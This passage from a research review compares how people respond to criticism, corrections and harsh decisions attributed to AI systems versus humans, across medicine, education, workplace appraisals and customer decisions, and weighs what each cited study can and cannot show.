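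Follow-up would complicate a comparison between doctors and AI, because a doctor can book a test and ask about it at the next visit. If more patients act on a doctor's advice, the reason may be the follow-up rather than the source of the advice. An experiment could separate the two by giving both groups the same follow-up.

How people respond to an AI's corrections may also depend on how much choice it leaves them. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Label, Debunk, or Nudge?*, compared AI systems that labelled health misinformation as false or debunked it with one that only nudged people to judge it for themselves. The nudge worked better for people with a strong need for control, apparently because they felt freer to decide. This fits the idea that corrections can threaten a person's freedom to choose. But the experiment had only 123 participants, and it didn't include a human source, so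 people might respond the same way to a nudge from a doctor.

### When an AI contradicts a clinician

An AI can tell clinicians that a diagnosis is wrong. This correction is hard to accept because it challenges their professional skill and may come after they have told the patient. The AI can also be mistaken, so how often clinicians accept its corrections does not by itself show whether they treat it fairly or whether its advice helps.

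Suppose that doctors receive 100 second opinions that contradict their first diagnosis. The second opinion is right in 60 cases, and the doctor was right in the other 40. Here are invented results for the same opinions under two labels:

| Label | Correct contradictions followed | Incorrect contradictions followed | Net diagnoses corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 42 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 26 |
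| AI | 30 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 26 |

The doctors defer to the colleague 58 times and to the AI 34 times, so they clearly discount the AI. But their patients are no worse off, because the doctors scrutinise the AI's opinions more closely and reject more of its mistakes. If they had followed 16 of the AI's incorrect contradictions, the net gain would have fallen to 14, and their distrust would have led to 12 fewer correct diagnoses. To distinguish these cases, an experiment has to include both correct and incorrect contradictions. It also has to present the same opinions under a colleague's name to show that the AI label is responsible.

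*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025) gives some indirect evidence of how clinicians regard AI. Licensed mental health clinicians read psychological advice from experts and from an AI without knowing which was which. They rated the two similarly for quality and empathy, and guessed who had written each answer no better than chance. However, they gave higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written.

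That could be prejudice against AI, but the clinicians were guessing which answers came from an expert. Someone who thinks experts write better answers will naturally guess that a good answer came from one. Randomly assigning the labels would show whether the label itself changed the ratings. The advice also did not contradict anything the clinicians had decided, so they could rate it without having to defend their own work.

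In experiments by Logg and colleagues, professional forecasters resisted an algorithm's advice, which gives some reason to expect that clinicians would too. But forecasters work with numbers and often find out whether they were right. A clinician may know things about a patient that the AI does not. This makes it more reasonable to overrule the AI, and harder for researchers to tell whether a clinician did so out of good judgement or pride.

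Clinicians may also have to consider how accepting an AI's correction looks to patients. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if they learned that the physician used AI, even for administrative work. Their average willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 when AI wasn't mentioned and 3.16 when the physician used it for diagnosis. A doctor could therefore believe an AI's correction and still hesitate to act on it openly. Patients might also think less of a doctor who had to ask a colleague, but the experiment didn't test this.

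## Do learners act on an AI's criticism as they would on a teacher's?

Students can often use a correction in their next draft or exercise, so researchers can observe what students do with an AI's criticism as well as what they think of it. But only a few of the experiments test criticism on its own, because most feedback on schoolwork mixes it with praise and advice.

### A coding tutorial with a slow AI

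In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) had 148 adults, beginners or near-beginners, work through an online tutorial on drawing pictures with code. At four points the learners submitted a program and received comments on it from an LLM. One learner, for example, read that all three corners of a triangle were in the same place, so it would show up as a single point. The comments depended on what each learner had written, but the LLM and its instructions were the same for everyone.

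One group knew that an AI wrote the comments and received them after 5 seconds. A second group also knew this but waited 60 seconds. The researchers told a third group that a human teaching assistant was reviewing their work, and this group also waited 60 seconds.

Feedback labelled as a teaching assistant's had to arrive slowly, because nobody would believe that a person had read a program and commented on it within five seconds. Comparing it only with a fast AI would have changed both the source and the wait, so the slow AI was needed to separate them. Learners with the slow AI wrote more complex programs than learners with the fast one, by 0.55 standard deviations (p = 0.008), perhaps because the pause gave them time to think. Without the slow AI, the researchers might have credited that improvement to the human label.

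Learners who believed a teaching assistant wrote their comments spent an average of 948 seconds on each module, compared with 741 seconds for learners with the slow AI. This difference of 28 percent, or 0.61 standard deviations (p = 0.013), narrowly missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Morris and Maes had set because they were testing five kinds of behaviour. Learners who believed in the teaching assistant did not write significantly longer or more complex programs, or rate the comments as significantly more helpful (4.44 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for the slow AI). In an earlier pilot with 25 people, Morris and Maes found larger differences in time and effort (0.88 to 1.56 standard deviations), but they had not controlled for how long learners waited for comments.

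However, 23 of the 50 people in the teaching assistant group did not believe that a human had written the comments. Compared with the people who knew they were dealing with a slow AI, they spent less time on each module (by 0.70 standard deviations) and wrote shorter (0.82) and less complex (0.77) programs. About a quarter of them said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7 to 10 percent of the other groups. Morris and Maes suggest that learners may lose interest when they sense that someone is deceiving them. If so, teachers who draft comments with an LLM and send them under their own name risk losing their students' interest.

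Leaving the doubters out of the main comparison creates the same problem here as in Ballot and colleagues' COVID-19 debates. The believers and doubters had similar coding experience and opinions of AI, but they said whether they believed in the assistant only after the tutorial. Someone bored from the start may have skimmed the comments, put in little effort and then decided that a machine must have written them.

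Counting everyone in the teaching assistant group avoids this problem. A rough calculation from the published effect sizes suggests that the doubters spent about 510 seconds on each module and the whole group averaged about 750, almost the same as the 741 seconds for the slow AI group. The whole group's programs were about 0.2 standard deviations less complex than the slow AI group's. So labelling the feedback as human made little difference on average, although an experiment with 50 people per group could easily miss a moderate effect. MIT Media Lab's *Same Feedback, Different Source*, a summary of the project, states that users "invest significantly less effort" with AI feedback, but this is true only in comparison with people who believed their feedback came from a human.

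### One tutor under two names

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) studied 27 students in introductory computer science courses. Each student had two half-hour tutoring sessions by text chat, in which they explained in plain English what short pieces of code did. The students believed that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same person taught both sessions. To explain the supposed AI's slow replies, the researchers told students that the replies were delayed to give them time to reflect. After the first ten students, the researchers stopped telling the tutor which label each student had seen.

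Students felt somewhat more connected to the human tutor (a median of 19 out of 24, compared with 16 for the AI) and enjoyed the session slightly more (11 out of 12, compared with 10). Neither difference was significant after the researchers corrected for testing four outcomes. Students felt equally competent with both tutors (10 out of 12). In interviews, 11 students questioned whether an AI could really care about them or connect with them.

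Students complained about mistakes equally often with the AI and human tutors, making five complaints about each. They complained that the tutor had marked a correct answer wrong, misunderstood a question, or set an easy problem when they wanted a hard one. Students thought less of a tutor who seemed to have made a mistake, but they usually played the mistake down, especially if the tutor admitted it. One student excused the AI by saying "AI doesn't remember a lot", and another said of the human tutor, "We humans make mistakes."

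Prahl and Van Swol's participants, by contrast, quickly stopped using a computer's advice after it made an error but were much more forgiving of a human. Ten complaints are too few to show that students forgive both equally. The mistakes also had little consequence for the students, since nobody was grading the sessions.

The closest thing to an unwelcome correction was the tutor's insistence on precise wording. Some students thought they had understood the code and resented losing credit for how they described it. Two complained about this only with the AI, one only with the human, and two with both. One student called the human's demand for a more elegant answer "kind of a waste of time". There is no sign in these numbers, which are again very small, that students found strict marking more annoying from an AI.

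Five students said they felt more pressure or anxiety with the human tutor. One felt free to make many mistakes in front of the AI because it wouldn't judge them, and another didn't want to overwhelm the human with questions. This fits the idea that a machine's corrections threaten a person's social image less. But some students said the pressure made them try harder, so reducing it may also make criticism easier to ignore.

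Vu and colleagues did not check whether students believed the labels. Several students remarked that the human tutor seemed like an AI, and one suspected it might actually be one. Such doubts could have hidden a difference between the labels' effects, as they may have in the coding tutorial.

### When the feedback differs as well as the source

Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, combined 41 studies with 4,813 students in total. They found no significant difference between AI and human feedback on any of the three outcomes they could pool. Positive numbers favour AI:

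| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance after feedback | 0.25 | −0.11 to 0.60 |
| Improvement from before to after | 0.36 | −0.37 to 1.10 |
| Students' opinion of the feedback | −0.20 | −0.67 to 0.27 |

Given the first interval, students are unlikely to perform much worse on average with AI feedback. But the results varied so widely that a new study of performance could plausibly find anything from a large disadvantage for AI (−0.87) to a very large advantage (1.37).

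The synthesis provides little evidence about discounting, because most of its studies gave the two groups different feedback. Of the 41 studies, 33 were about language and writing. At least 20 used older rule-based programs, which mostly correct grammar and sentences, and only five used generative models such as ChatGPT. A rule-based program might mark every missing comma within seconds, while a teacher might return the essay a week later with two comments on its argument. If the program's thoroughness raised students' scores by 0.40 standard deviations and their distrust of machines lowered them by 0.15, the study would show only a net advantage of 0.25 for AI, which would hide the discount.

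Human feedback can also lead to more improvement because of its content. In *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2024), students improved their programming assignments more after comments from an instructor than after comments from an AI. According to Vu and colleagues, the students did not know which kind they had received, so they can't have been reacting to a label. Weidlich and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher, peer or AI*, found that LLM feedback led to less improvement than teacher or peer feedback on one of their measures, but the comments themselves differed in this study too.

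Employers face the same mixture of effects. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* describes how AI feedback can be a valuable management tool but loses some of its value when companies tell employees that it came from AI.

### Lower ratings but similar revisions

Unlike the trial of AI feedback for scientific reviewers, several experiments have given students identical written comments under different labels. In *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment*, 282 American college students read the same message, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human instructor. They rated it more useful, more relevant to them and easier to act on when it had the instructor's label. They did not feel significantly more judged by the instructor, and the label did not significantly affect how much they engaged with revising their work.

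Students also thought that the instructor had put more into the feedback. This perception, unlike their views of AI's competence, statistically accounted for the differences in how useful they found the feedback and how easy it was to act on. When a teacher spends time commenting on an essay, the student can see that someone thought it was worth the trouble. An AI can produce the same comment with almost no effort. A student might therefore agree with everything the AI wrote and still care less about it, without needing any of the excuses that Dana used against her critic. Students who found the comments useful may also have concluded that somebody must have worked hard on them.

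*Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* reports a smaller experiment with 52 advanced learners of Chinese. All received the same AI-generated comments on an essay, attributed to either an AI or an experienced teacher. The comments attributed to the teacher got higher ratings on all seven scales, from accuracy to usefulness, but none of the differences was significant. The paper presents these differences as evidence of bias against AI, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion.

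The learners with the AI label made significantly more revisions (p = 0.017), mainly by replacing parts of their text. The study suggests that they may have worried less about being judged and felt freer to experiment. They may also have accepted the suggestions more mechanically, and a count of revisions doesn't show whether the essay got better. The larger American experiment found no such difference, so it is too early to conclude that students work harder on an AI's comments.

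Students' ratings don't always favour humans. In *Quality counts?*, 173 university students rated messages credited to either educators or LLMs. They preferred detailed feedback with worked examples to a bare evaluation, and judged the messages by their quality rather than their label. Vu and colleagues describe other experiments with labelled sources in which students trusted feedback from an AI more than from a human, and one in which they trusted a human grader more. The kind of human probably matters, as it did with health advice.

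Vu and colleagues also describe older experiments in which Lipnevich and Smith told students that detailed comments on their essays came from either an instructor or a computer. The stated source had little effect on how well the students then did. In a follow-up, however, some students who thought a computer had assessed them dismissed its praise because they assumed it was programmed to praise everyone. That was reasonable if they were right about the program, but it means a machine could be at a greater disadvantage when it praises people than when it corrects them.

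### Feedback that is only negative

None of the experiments so far separates people's response to bad news from their response to feedback in general. *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) tested only negative feedback, in four experiments. In the first, 128 people imagined working in a call centre and read feedback from either a sales manager or an AI system saying that their performance was below average. In the second, 160 employees from various companies answered a question from a supposed ability test. The task was either objective (forecasting sales) or subjective (resolving a conflict between colleagues). All of them then read that they had done worse than 80 percent of their colleagues.

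In *When humans and computers induce social stress through negative feedback*, Thuillard, Adams and colleagues (2022) used harsher criticism and measured what people did next. Their second experiment began with word puzzles so difficult that almost everyone did badly. Participants then waited five minutes for a sheet of feedback from either an unseen supervisor or "deep-learning-based software". The sheet contained phrases such as "Extremely low score" but no advice. A control group received no feedback. All 89 participants then took tests of attention and creativity.

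| Experiment and measure | Human label | AI or computer label |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, call centre: wish to improve (out of 7) | 4.94 | 5.49 |
| Wang and colleagues, objective task: wish to improve | 4.60 | 5.71 |
| Wang and colleagues, subjective task: wish to improve | 6.13 | 5.63 |
| Thuillard and colleagues: items marked correctly in attention test | 513.6 | 526.7 |
| Thuillard and colleagues: word puzzles solved (out of 15) | 9.1 | 8.5 |
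| Thuillard and colleagues: score for thinking of many uses for objects | 4.4 | 6.0 |

In the first three rows, employees were significantly more eager to improve when an AI rather than a human criticised their sales forecast, but significantly less eager when it criticised how they handled a conflict. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that people prefer humans when a task seems to call for personal attention. But people's response to the AI hardly depended on the task (5.71 and 5.63), while their response to the human ranged from 4.60 to 6.13. The AI seems to have done better on the forecast mainly because people resented or doubted a human's criticism of it.

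Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether people blamed the result on themselves or on something outside their control. On objective tasks, people were more likely to blame themselves when the verdict came from an AI, which suggests that they found an AI's verdict harder to explain away. Morris and Maes, however, found that the source made no significant difference to how learners rated technical comments compared with creative ones (p = 0.22). The creative comments in their study were mostly friendly suggestions, such as trying different colours, so learners had little to resist.

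People may also want to improve without accepting the criticism. An employee may resolve to do better because the criticism was fair, or to prove an unfair manager wrong. Thuillard and colleagues measured later performance instead of relying on people's stated wish to improve, and found that the source of the criticism had little effect. Scores did not differ significantly between people criticised by a human and people criticised by the computer. The only significant difference was that people criticised by the computer thought of more uses for objects than people who had received no feedback. With about 30 people in each group and several tests, this difference could easily be due to chance.

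Ratings again did not match performance. People considered the computer's criticism less fair than the supervisor's (p = 0.007), yet it distracted them less from their work (p = 0.04). They were about equally angry and stressed whether the criticism was attributed to the computer or the supervisor, which is evidence that criticism from a machine does hurt. Their later scores show only that the insult did not put them off their work. The sheet contained no usable advice, so the experiment could not measure whether they would have followed a computer's advice.

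Neither of these studies compared an AI's criticism with its praise. *To learn or not learn from AI?* (Turel, 2025) varied both the source of feedback and whether it was positive or negative, in four preregistered experiments with 1,766 people. Participants received feedback containing new information and later took a memory test on it. They remembered more after negative feedback from an AI than after negative feedback from a human, but the source made no difference when the feedback was positive.

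Turel's participants remembered more criticism from an AI than from a person, the opposite of what we would expect if people were especially quick to dismiss an AI's criticism. They still showed *mnemic neglect*, the tendency to forget information that threatens one's view of oneself, when an AI criticized them. The criticism also made them angry and lowered their self-esteem. Turel's test doesn't measure whether they agreed with the criticism or changed how they worked, and people can remember a criticism in detail because they think it is absurd.

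### Learning from failed programs

Outside the laboratory, *Learning from machines* (Zou, Ertug and Roulet, 2024) examined how people learn from failure on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. Its 1.5 million observations came from more than 93,000 participants in 988 contests between 2010 and 2018, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *How AI can make us more receptive to negative feedback* (2024). When a contestant submitted a faulty program, an automated checker reported that it contained errors but did not explain how to fix them. Other contestants could also inspect the program and earn points for successfully pointing out mistakes.

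Contestants learned from the checker's criticism, as measured by how they ranked against others. It also seemed to make them learn more from their rivals' criticism, particularly when both concerned related tasks. Zou and colleagues suggest that failing a machine's test makes people more aware that they have something to learn, so they pay more attention to what other people tell them.

The study is valuable because it tracks real performance after purely negative feedback, on a scale no experiment has matched. But it didn't test identical criticism labelled as coming from a human or a machine. The checker and the rivals found different mistakes, and contestants who failed more often may have differed in ambition or in how many problems they attempted. Contestants also trusted the checker because its designers built it to catch nearly every possible error, whereas a chatbot's feedback on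 an essay is much easier to dispute. Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that people would be more likely to accept an AI's advice on a report or presentation than a human's, but a contest with clear right and wrong answers can't establish this.

Students and contestants in all these studies received criticism whether they wanted it or not. People who can choose when to ask an AI for feedback may avoid the most helpful kind. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* found that users of an online platform were far more likely to ask for AI feedback after a success than after a failure. Feedback on failures improved their later performance, while feedback on successes made it worse. More skilled users asked about their failures more often and benefited more, so access to the AI widened the skill gap. The study had no human adviser for comparison, and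 people may be just as reluctant to show a teacher their failures.

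## Do people accept a harsh verdict more readily from an AI?

A student can often use a critical comment to improve the next draft, whereas an employee who loses a bonus or a job can only put up with the decision or challenge it. Such decisions are harsher than most corrections, but they usually carry the same message, that the person's work or conduct fell short.

### Losing a dispute, a bonus or a job

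Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, report six experiments with 2,794 people on how fair such decisions seem. In one, 421 Americans imagined a dispute with a coworker over the credit for a project and a bonus. Either a human resources manager with ten years of experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel records then decided for or against them. On a seven-point scale, people who lost the dispute rated the AI as fairer than the manager by 0.53 points (95 percent interval 0.13 to 0.93). In a similar experiment, 177 students in Asia who imagined losing a job offer after an internship rated the AI as fairer by 0.72 points (0.22 to 1.22).

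When people won, the manager scored higher than the AI in both experiments, by 0.31 and 0.23 points, but neither difference was significant. A rough combination of the two results gives a difference of about 0.28 points, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.58. People may therefore prefer to hear good news from a human, but neither experiment was large enough to establish this.

Two more experiments, with 886 people in total, described an employee who caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. The company let the employee off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. People who imagined being dismissed thought the AI was fairer than a human, and this predicted that they would find the decision more acceptable and feel more committed to the company. There was no significant effect of this kind for the suspension. A suspension is also bad news, so bad news alone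 does not seem enough to give the AI an advantage. Perhaps people look for bias only when a penalty seems out of proportion.

Choi and Chao also tested a real but minor disappointment. They had 218 students practise clicking on dots on a screen, then told each of them that either an AI or a research assistant had found their performance unsatisfactory. The students had to do five extra rounds of practice before the final round. Those who thought their assessor was unemotional tended to think it was fair, and those who thought it was fair tended to score higher in the final round. A similar chain with objectivity in place of lack of emotion was not significant. But the students gave these ratings after the final round, so a good score may have improved their opinion of the assessor.

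The last experiment tested whether a warning about bias removes the AI's advantage. All 1,092 participants imagined losing the bonus dispute, and some of those with the AI first read that algorithms learn from human decisions and can copy human biases. Choi and Chao report that participants saw the AI as significantly fairer than the manager without this warning, but not with it. In a later summary for managers, Chao and Choi write that people who read the warning reacted the same way to the AI and the manager.

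The figures support a weaker conclusion. The published coefficients measure how far each group was from the average of all three. The AI's fairness rating was 0.14 points above that average without the warning and 0.01 above it with the warning, so the manager's was 0.15 below. This gives the AI a lead over the manager of about 0.29 points without the warning and 0.16 with it. Both leads, and the 0.13-point difference between them, have margins of error of about 0.2. The warning may have halved the AI's lead, removed it or done nothing. Choi and Chao acknowledge that some of the lead may persist.

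Other researchers have found that AI decisions seem less fair. Jones-Jang and Park found this with failed operations and lost lawsuits, and Thuillard and colleagues found it with harsh criticism. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of how school students respond to decisions by teachers and AI, also describes conflicting results from earlier research. Choi and Chao's scenarios favoured the AI in one respect, because they described a system that had reviewed similar cases, company policy and the employee's past behaviour. This addresses the common complaint that a machine doesn't understand the case. In the final experiment, the AI and the manager had only the case and the company's manuals, and the AI's lead was smaller.

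### Who gets the credit and who gets the blame

Customers seem to react differently from employees. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies in which people learned that a human or an algorithm had accepted or rejected them. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2022), where two of the researchers worked, the participants' applications included ones for loans and memberships, and they said what they thought of the company after learning the decision. They thought less of it when an algorithm had accepted them than when an employee had. This difference shrank after a rejection, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms* describes customers as equally unhappy whether an algorithm or a person rejected them.

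Yalcin and colleagues explain this by how people take credit and assign blame. When an employee accepts an applicant, the applicant can conclude that the employee saw something special in them. That is harder to believe of an algorithm, which seems to treat the applicant as a number. After a rejection, people want to blame whoever made the decision, and they find a human and an algorithm about equally easy to blame. Knowledge at Wharton quotes one of the researchers, Stefano Puntoni, as saying that people "just use different strategies" for each. For example, an applicant might call the employee prejudiced and the algorithm crude, and feel equally justified in ignoring either.

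Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023), in *Bad News?*, found a clearer advantage for AI. Their participants received offers that were better or worse than they expected. When the offer was worse, people were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI. When it was better, they responded more positively to a human. In the paper's example, a customer takes a ride downtown and finds that the return trip costs three times as much. If a person sets the higher price, the customer may suspect greed, but few people think a pricing program is greedy. People also don't think the program is kind, so they give it less credit for a bargain.

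| | Good news | Bad news | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Chao | No significant difference | AI better | Fairness of the decision maker |
| Yalcin and colleagues | Human better | Little difference | The company |
| Garvey and colleagues | Human better | AI better | The offer, and whether to buy |

In all three sets of experiments, the AI did better relative to the human when the news was bad. This is the opposite of what we would expect if bad news made people distrust AI more, and it matches the pattern Gelbrich and colleagues found across many studies of customers. The results differ on whether the AI only matches the human when the news is bad or surpasses it.

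Choi and Chao suggest that their results differ from those of Yalcin and colleagues because their own participants already belonged to the organisation and could lose something, while applicants could only miss a gain. This explanation fits dismissal well, but an employee who is denied a bonus has also only missed a gain. The difference in what the studies measured may matter more. Yalcin and colleagues asked about the company, and people can resent a company for using an algorithm even if they think the algorithm is impartial.

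The explanations also have different implications for ordinary corrections. If an AI has an advantage because it seems to have no selfish motive, the advantage should appear only when a human critic would have something to gain. A business gains from a higher price, but a colleague who finds a mistake in Dana's chart usually gains nothing. If the advantage comes from the AI's lack of emotion, it should be largest when the human critic seems angry or has favourites. And if people can blame an algorithm as easily as a person, there may be no advantage. Garvey and colleagues recommend using AI to deliver high prices, negative evaluations and rejections, but the results of Yalcin and colleagues give little reason to expect it to help with rejections.

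### Accepting a verdict without believing it

An employee can accept a decision, and consider the decision maker fair, but still think the decision is wrong. Choi and Chao asked about acceptance and fairness, but not about whether the employee deserved to lose.

Even the evidence on acceptance is indirect. Choi and Chao used mediation analyses to estimate how much perceived fairness changed acceptance. In the American bonus experiment, people saw the AI as fairer after a loss, and this difference predicted about 0.4 points more acceptance on a seven-point scale. But the AI could also have annoyed people in ways that cancelled out this benefit.

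Chao and Choi go further in their summary and describe people as "far less inclined to question or appeal" a negative decision from an AI. Nobody in the experiments had an opportunity to appeal. If people did appeal less often, it would not necessarily mean that they agreed with the AI more. Suppose that Dana appeals against losing a bonus only if

P(decision is wrong) × P(appeal succeeds if it is wrong) × value of the bonus > cost of appealing

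She is 80 percent sure the decision is wrong, the bonus is worth $1,000 to her, and the effort and awkwardness of an appeal would cost her the equivalent of $150. If she thinks a manager would reverse a wrong decision 25 percent of the time, appealing is worth 0.8 × 0.25 × $1,000 = $200, so she appeals. If she thinks the chance is only 10 percent when an AI made the decision, appealing is worth $80, so she does not appeal. She is equally sure in both cases that the decision is wrong, but an observer who counted appeals would conclude she trusted the AI more.

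Because employees complain less, a company may think the AI is working well even if its decisions are unfair. Chao and Choi warn that "the primary risk is not rebellion, but resignation", and recommend that companies provide human review and a formal way to appeal. Similarly, someone who stops arguing with a chatbot about a false belief may still believe it and have decided that arguing is pointless.

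### Bad appraisals at work

A performance appraisal is closer to an ordinary correction, because the employee is supposed to learn from it. Researchers can ask whether people think less of their own work after a bad appraisal, and whether they want to improve.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback*, ran three experiments with full-time employees. In two of them, people imagined working at a media company and read that their work was late, full of errors and in the bottom 30 percent of their department. In the third, they came up with ideas for an office coffee area, then read that their performance was in the bottom 30 percent, whatever they had written. Either an immediate supervisor or an AI system delivered the verdict. Participants then rated their shame and their confidence in their own ability (self-efficacy) on five-point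 scales.

| Participants | Shame, supervisor | Shame, AI | Confidence, supervisor | Confidence, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 293 in China, imagined appraisal | 3.59 | 3.34 | 2.61 | 2.37 |
| 207 in the United States, imagined appraisal | 3.47 | 3.05 | 3.45 | 2.63 |
| 272 in China, real creative task | 3.04 | 2.67 | 2.83 | 2.46 |

People felt less ashamed when the AI criticised them but also less confident in their ability, and all six differences were significant. The lower shame fits the theory that criticism from a machine threatens a person's social image less. Li and colleagues present the lower confidence as a harmful effect of AI feedback. It may be, but we would also expect it if people took the AI's verdict more seriously. Somebody who dismissed the verdict as a machine's mistake would have no reason to doubt their ability.

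Li and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI's appraisal as accurate and free of personal bias, which makes it harder to dismiss. They did not ask participants whether the appraisal was accurate, so other explanations remain possible. Participants in the AI versions were also told that the company had introduced a system to assess its staff, and they may have felt less sure of coping in a workplace like that. None of the experiments included praise, so we can't tell whether praise from an AI would also have raised confidence more than praise from a supervisor.

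Among the Americans, the AI's criticism lowered confidence more than the supervisor's did, mainly in people who thought they knew a lot about AI. Their confidence was 1.22 points lower after criticism from the AI than from the supervisor. Among people who thought they knew little, the difference was 0.37 points and not statistically significant. Li and colleagues tried to confirm this in the creative task by first giving everyone a test about AI and making up the results. People told they had beaten 90 percent of others averaged 3.07 for confidence after the supervisor's criticism and 2.40 after the AI's. Among those told they had beaten only 10 percent, the averages were 2.61 and 2.52.

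The invented results probably encouraged the people who were told they had done well, as well as changing how much they thought they knew. These people stayed fairly confident when a supervisor criticised them, but criticism from the AI seems to have removed that encouragement. This could be because they respected AI more, or because a second automatic verdict seemed to overrule the first.

Li and colleagues also asked about withdrawal, such as thoughts of staying away from work. In the American experiment, lower shame under the AI predicted 0.10 points less withdrawal, while lower confidence predicted 0.12 points more. In the creative task, the figures were 0.09 less and 0.08 more. The combined effect was close to zero both times, so a company that switched from supervisors to AI would have little reason to expect these two causes to change withdrawal overall.

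Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, found a much larger disadvantage for AI. They asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine an appraisal from their supervisor that praised them for meeting deadlines but told them to pay more attention to joint discussions and communication. Everyone read the same appraisal, but what they were told about how the supervisor had produced it varied. On a seven-point scale, willingness to correct the mistake averaged 6.02 when the supervisor wrote the appraisal personally, 5.56 when the supervisor wrote it and polished it with AI, 5.18 when AI wrote it and the supervisor reviewed it, and 4.43 when AI wrote it and the supervisor sent it unchanged.

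This is one of the largest label effects on a correction, but it may have little to do with whether people believed the AI. In this scenario, the supervisor let an AI do part of the job and passed on the result unchanged. Employees may reasonably feel that such a boss doesn't care about them, and advice to communicate better is particularly irritating from someone who won't write the appraisal themselves. Participants also expected the AI's appraisal to worsen their relationship with the supervisor (3.23, where 4 means no change), while they expected the human one to improve it (4.69). They may have refused to make an effort because the supervisor hadn't made one. American students similarly seemed to value an instructor's comments for the effort behind them.

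Only 123 of Marót and colleagues' participants correctly recalled how the supervisor had produced the appraisal. The effects were generally larger among these people, which suggests that confusion weakened them in the full sample. But participants were predicting how they would react to an imaginary event, just after reading a prominent statement about AI, and Marót and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the differences.

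Wang and colleagues found that AI criticism motivates employees more on objective tasks but less on subjective ones, which helps to reconcile these results. Advice about communication is subjective and personal, so an AI should do badly there, as it did in the Hungarian study. Li and colleagues' results fit less well, since AI criticism lowered confidence both for late, faulty work and for creative ideas. But confidence is different from the wish to improve, and a salesperson who believes an AI's verdict on a forecast may lose confidence and work harder as a result.

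None of these experiments tracked employees at work. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* used a field experiment and found that employees became less productive when they learned that their feedback came from an AI. This is evidence that AI labels can affect real work as well as imagined reactions. However, the feedback was not limited to criticism, so productivity might have fallen because praise meant less to employees when it came from an AI.

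### Harsh verdicts on other people

People review many harsh automated verdicts before they take effect. For example, a teacher may check an automated grade, or a manager an automated appraisal. If these reviewers trust a machine's harsh verdicts too much, the students or employees being judged suffer the consequences.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, all clearly marked as correct or incorrect, and a recommended grade of 5 out of 10 from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the student deserved 8 and the recommendation was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the student deserved 2 and the recommendation was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade,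 and the researchers measured how far it was from the right one.

| Recommendation of 5 out of 10 | Average error after a colleague's grade | Average error after an AI's grade | Adjusted effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (student deserved 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (student deserved 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when it came from the AI. They left roughly 53 percent of the original three-point error in place when the AI had made it and 46 percent when a colleague had. The difference is 0.20 points, or about 14 percent of the average error that remained after a colleague's grade. Adjusting for differences between the teachers raises it to 22 percent. A student would lose only a fraction of a point because of the label.

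The label had no significant effect on lenient grades, but that estimate is so imprecise that the effect could be as large as it was on harsh ones. When Goulas and colleagues analysed harsh and lenient grades together, however, they found a significant difference in the label's effect, which supports their conclusion that teachers defer to an AI specifically when it grades harshly.

The deference is surprising because the teachers did not think highly of AI graders. They rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague whether its grade was harsh or lenient. At the end of the survey, they were neutral on average about whether AI can grade fairly (0.03 on a scale from −5 to 5) and slightly unwilling to let it grade (−1.03). In written comments, several asked how an algorithm could take account of illness, learning difficulties or a student's family circumstances.

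Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI's perceived ability accounts for about 73 percent of the effect. This is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, which put the colleague's ability above the AI's. If teachers let a harsh grade stand because they thought the grader was able, they should have deferred more to the colleague. Goulas and colleagues point out that the colleague's advantage in rated ability was smaller when the grade was harsh, and suggest that severity makes a grader look competent. That could explain why a harsh grade hurt the AI's reputation less than a lenient one, but not why teachers followed the AI more than a colleague they rated higher. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice.

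Choi and Chao's explanation does not fit easily either, because the teachers rated the AI as less fair than the colleague. Perhaps the teachers expected a program to apply a marking rule they had overlooked, or felt freer to overrule a colleague whose judgement they understood. Either could be true even if they did not believe that 5 was the right grade.

The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The AI label added between 0.44 and 0.53 points to the error in these groups, while the effect was small and not significant in the comparison groups. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology are better at catching its mistakes. The professional forecasters who resisted an algorithm in Logg and colleagues' experiments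 would have had to revise their own estimates, but the teachers had not yet graded the exercise, so they had no earlier judgment to revise.

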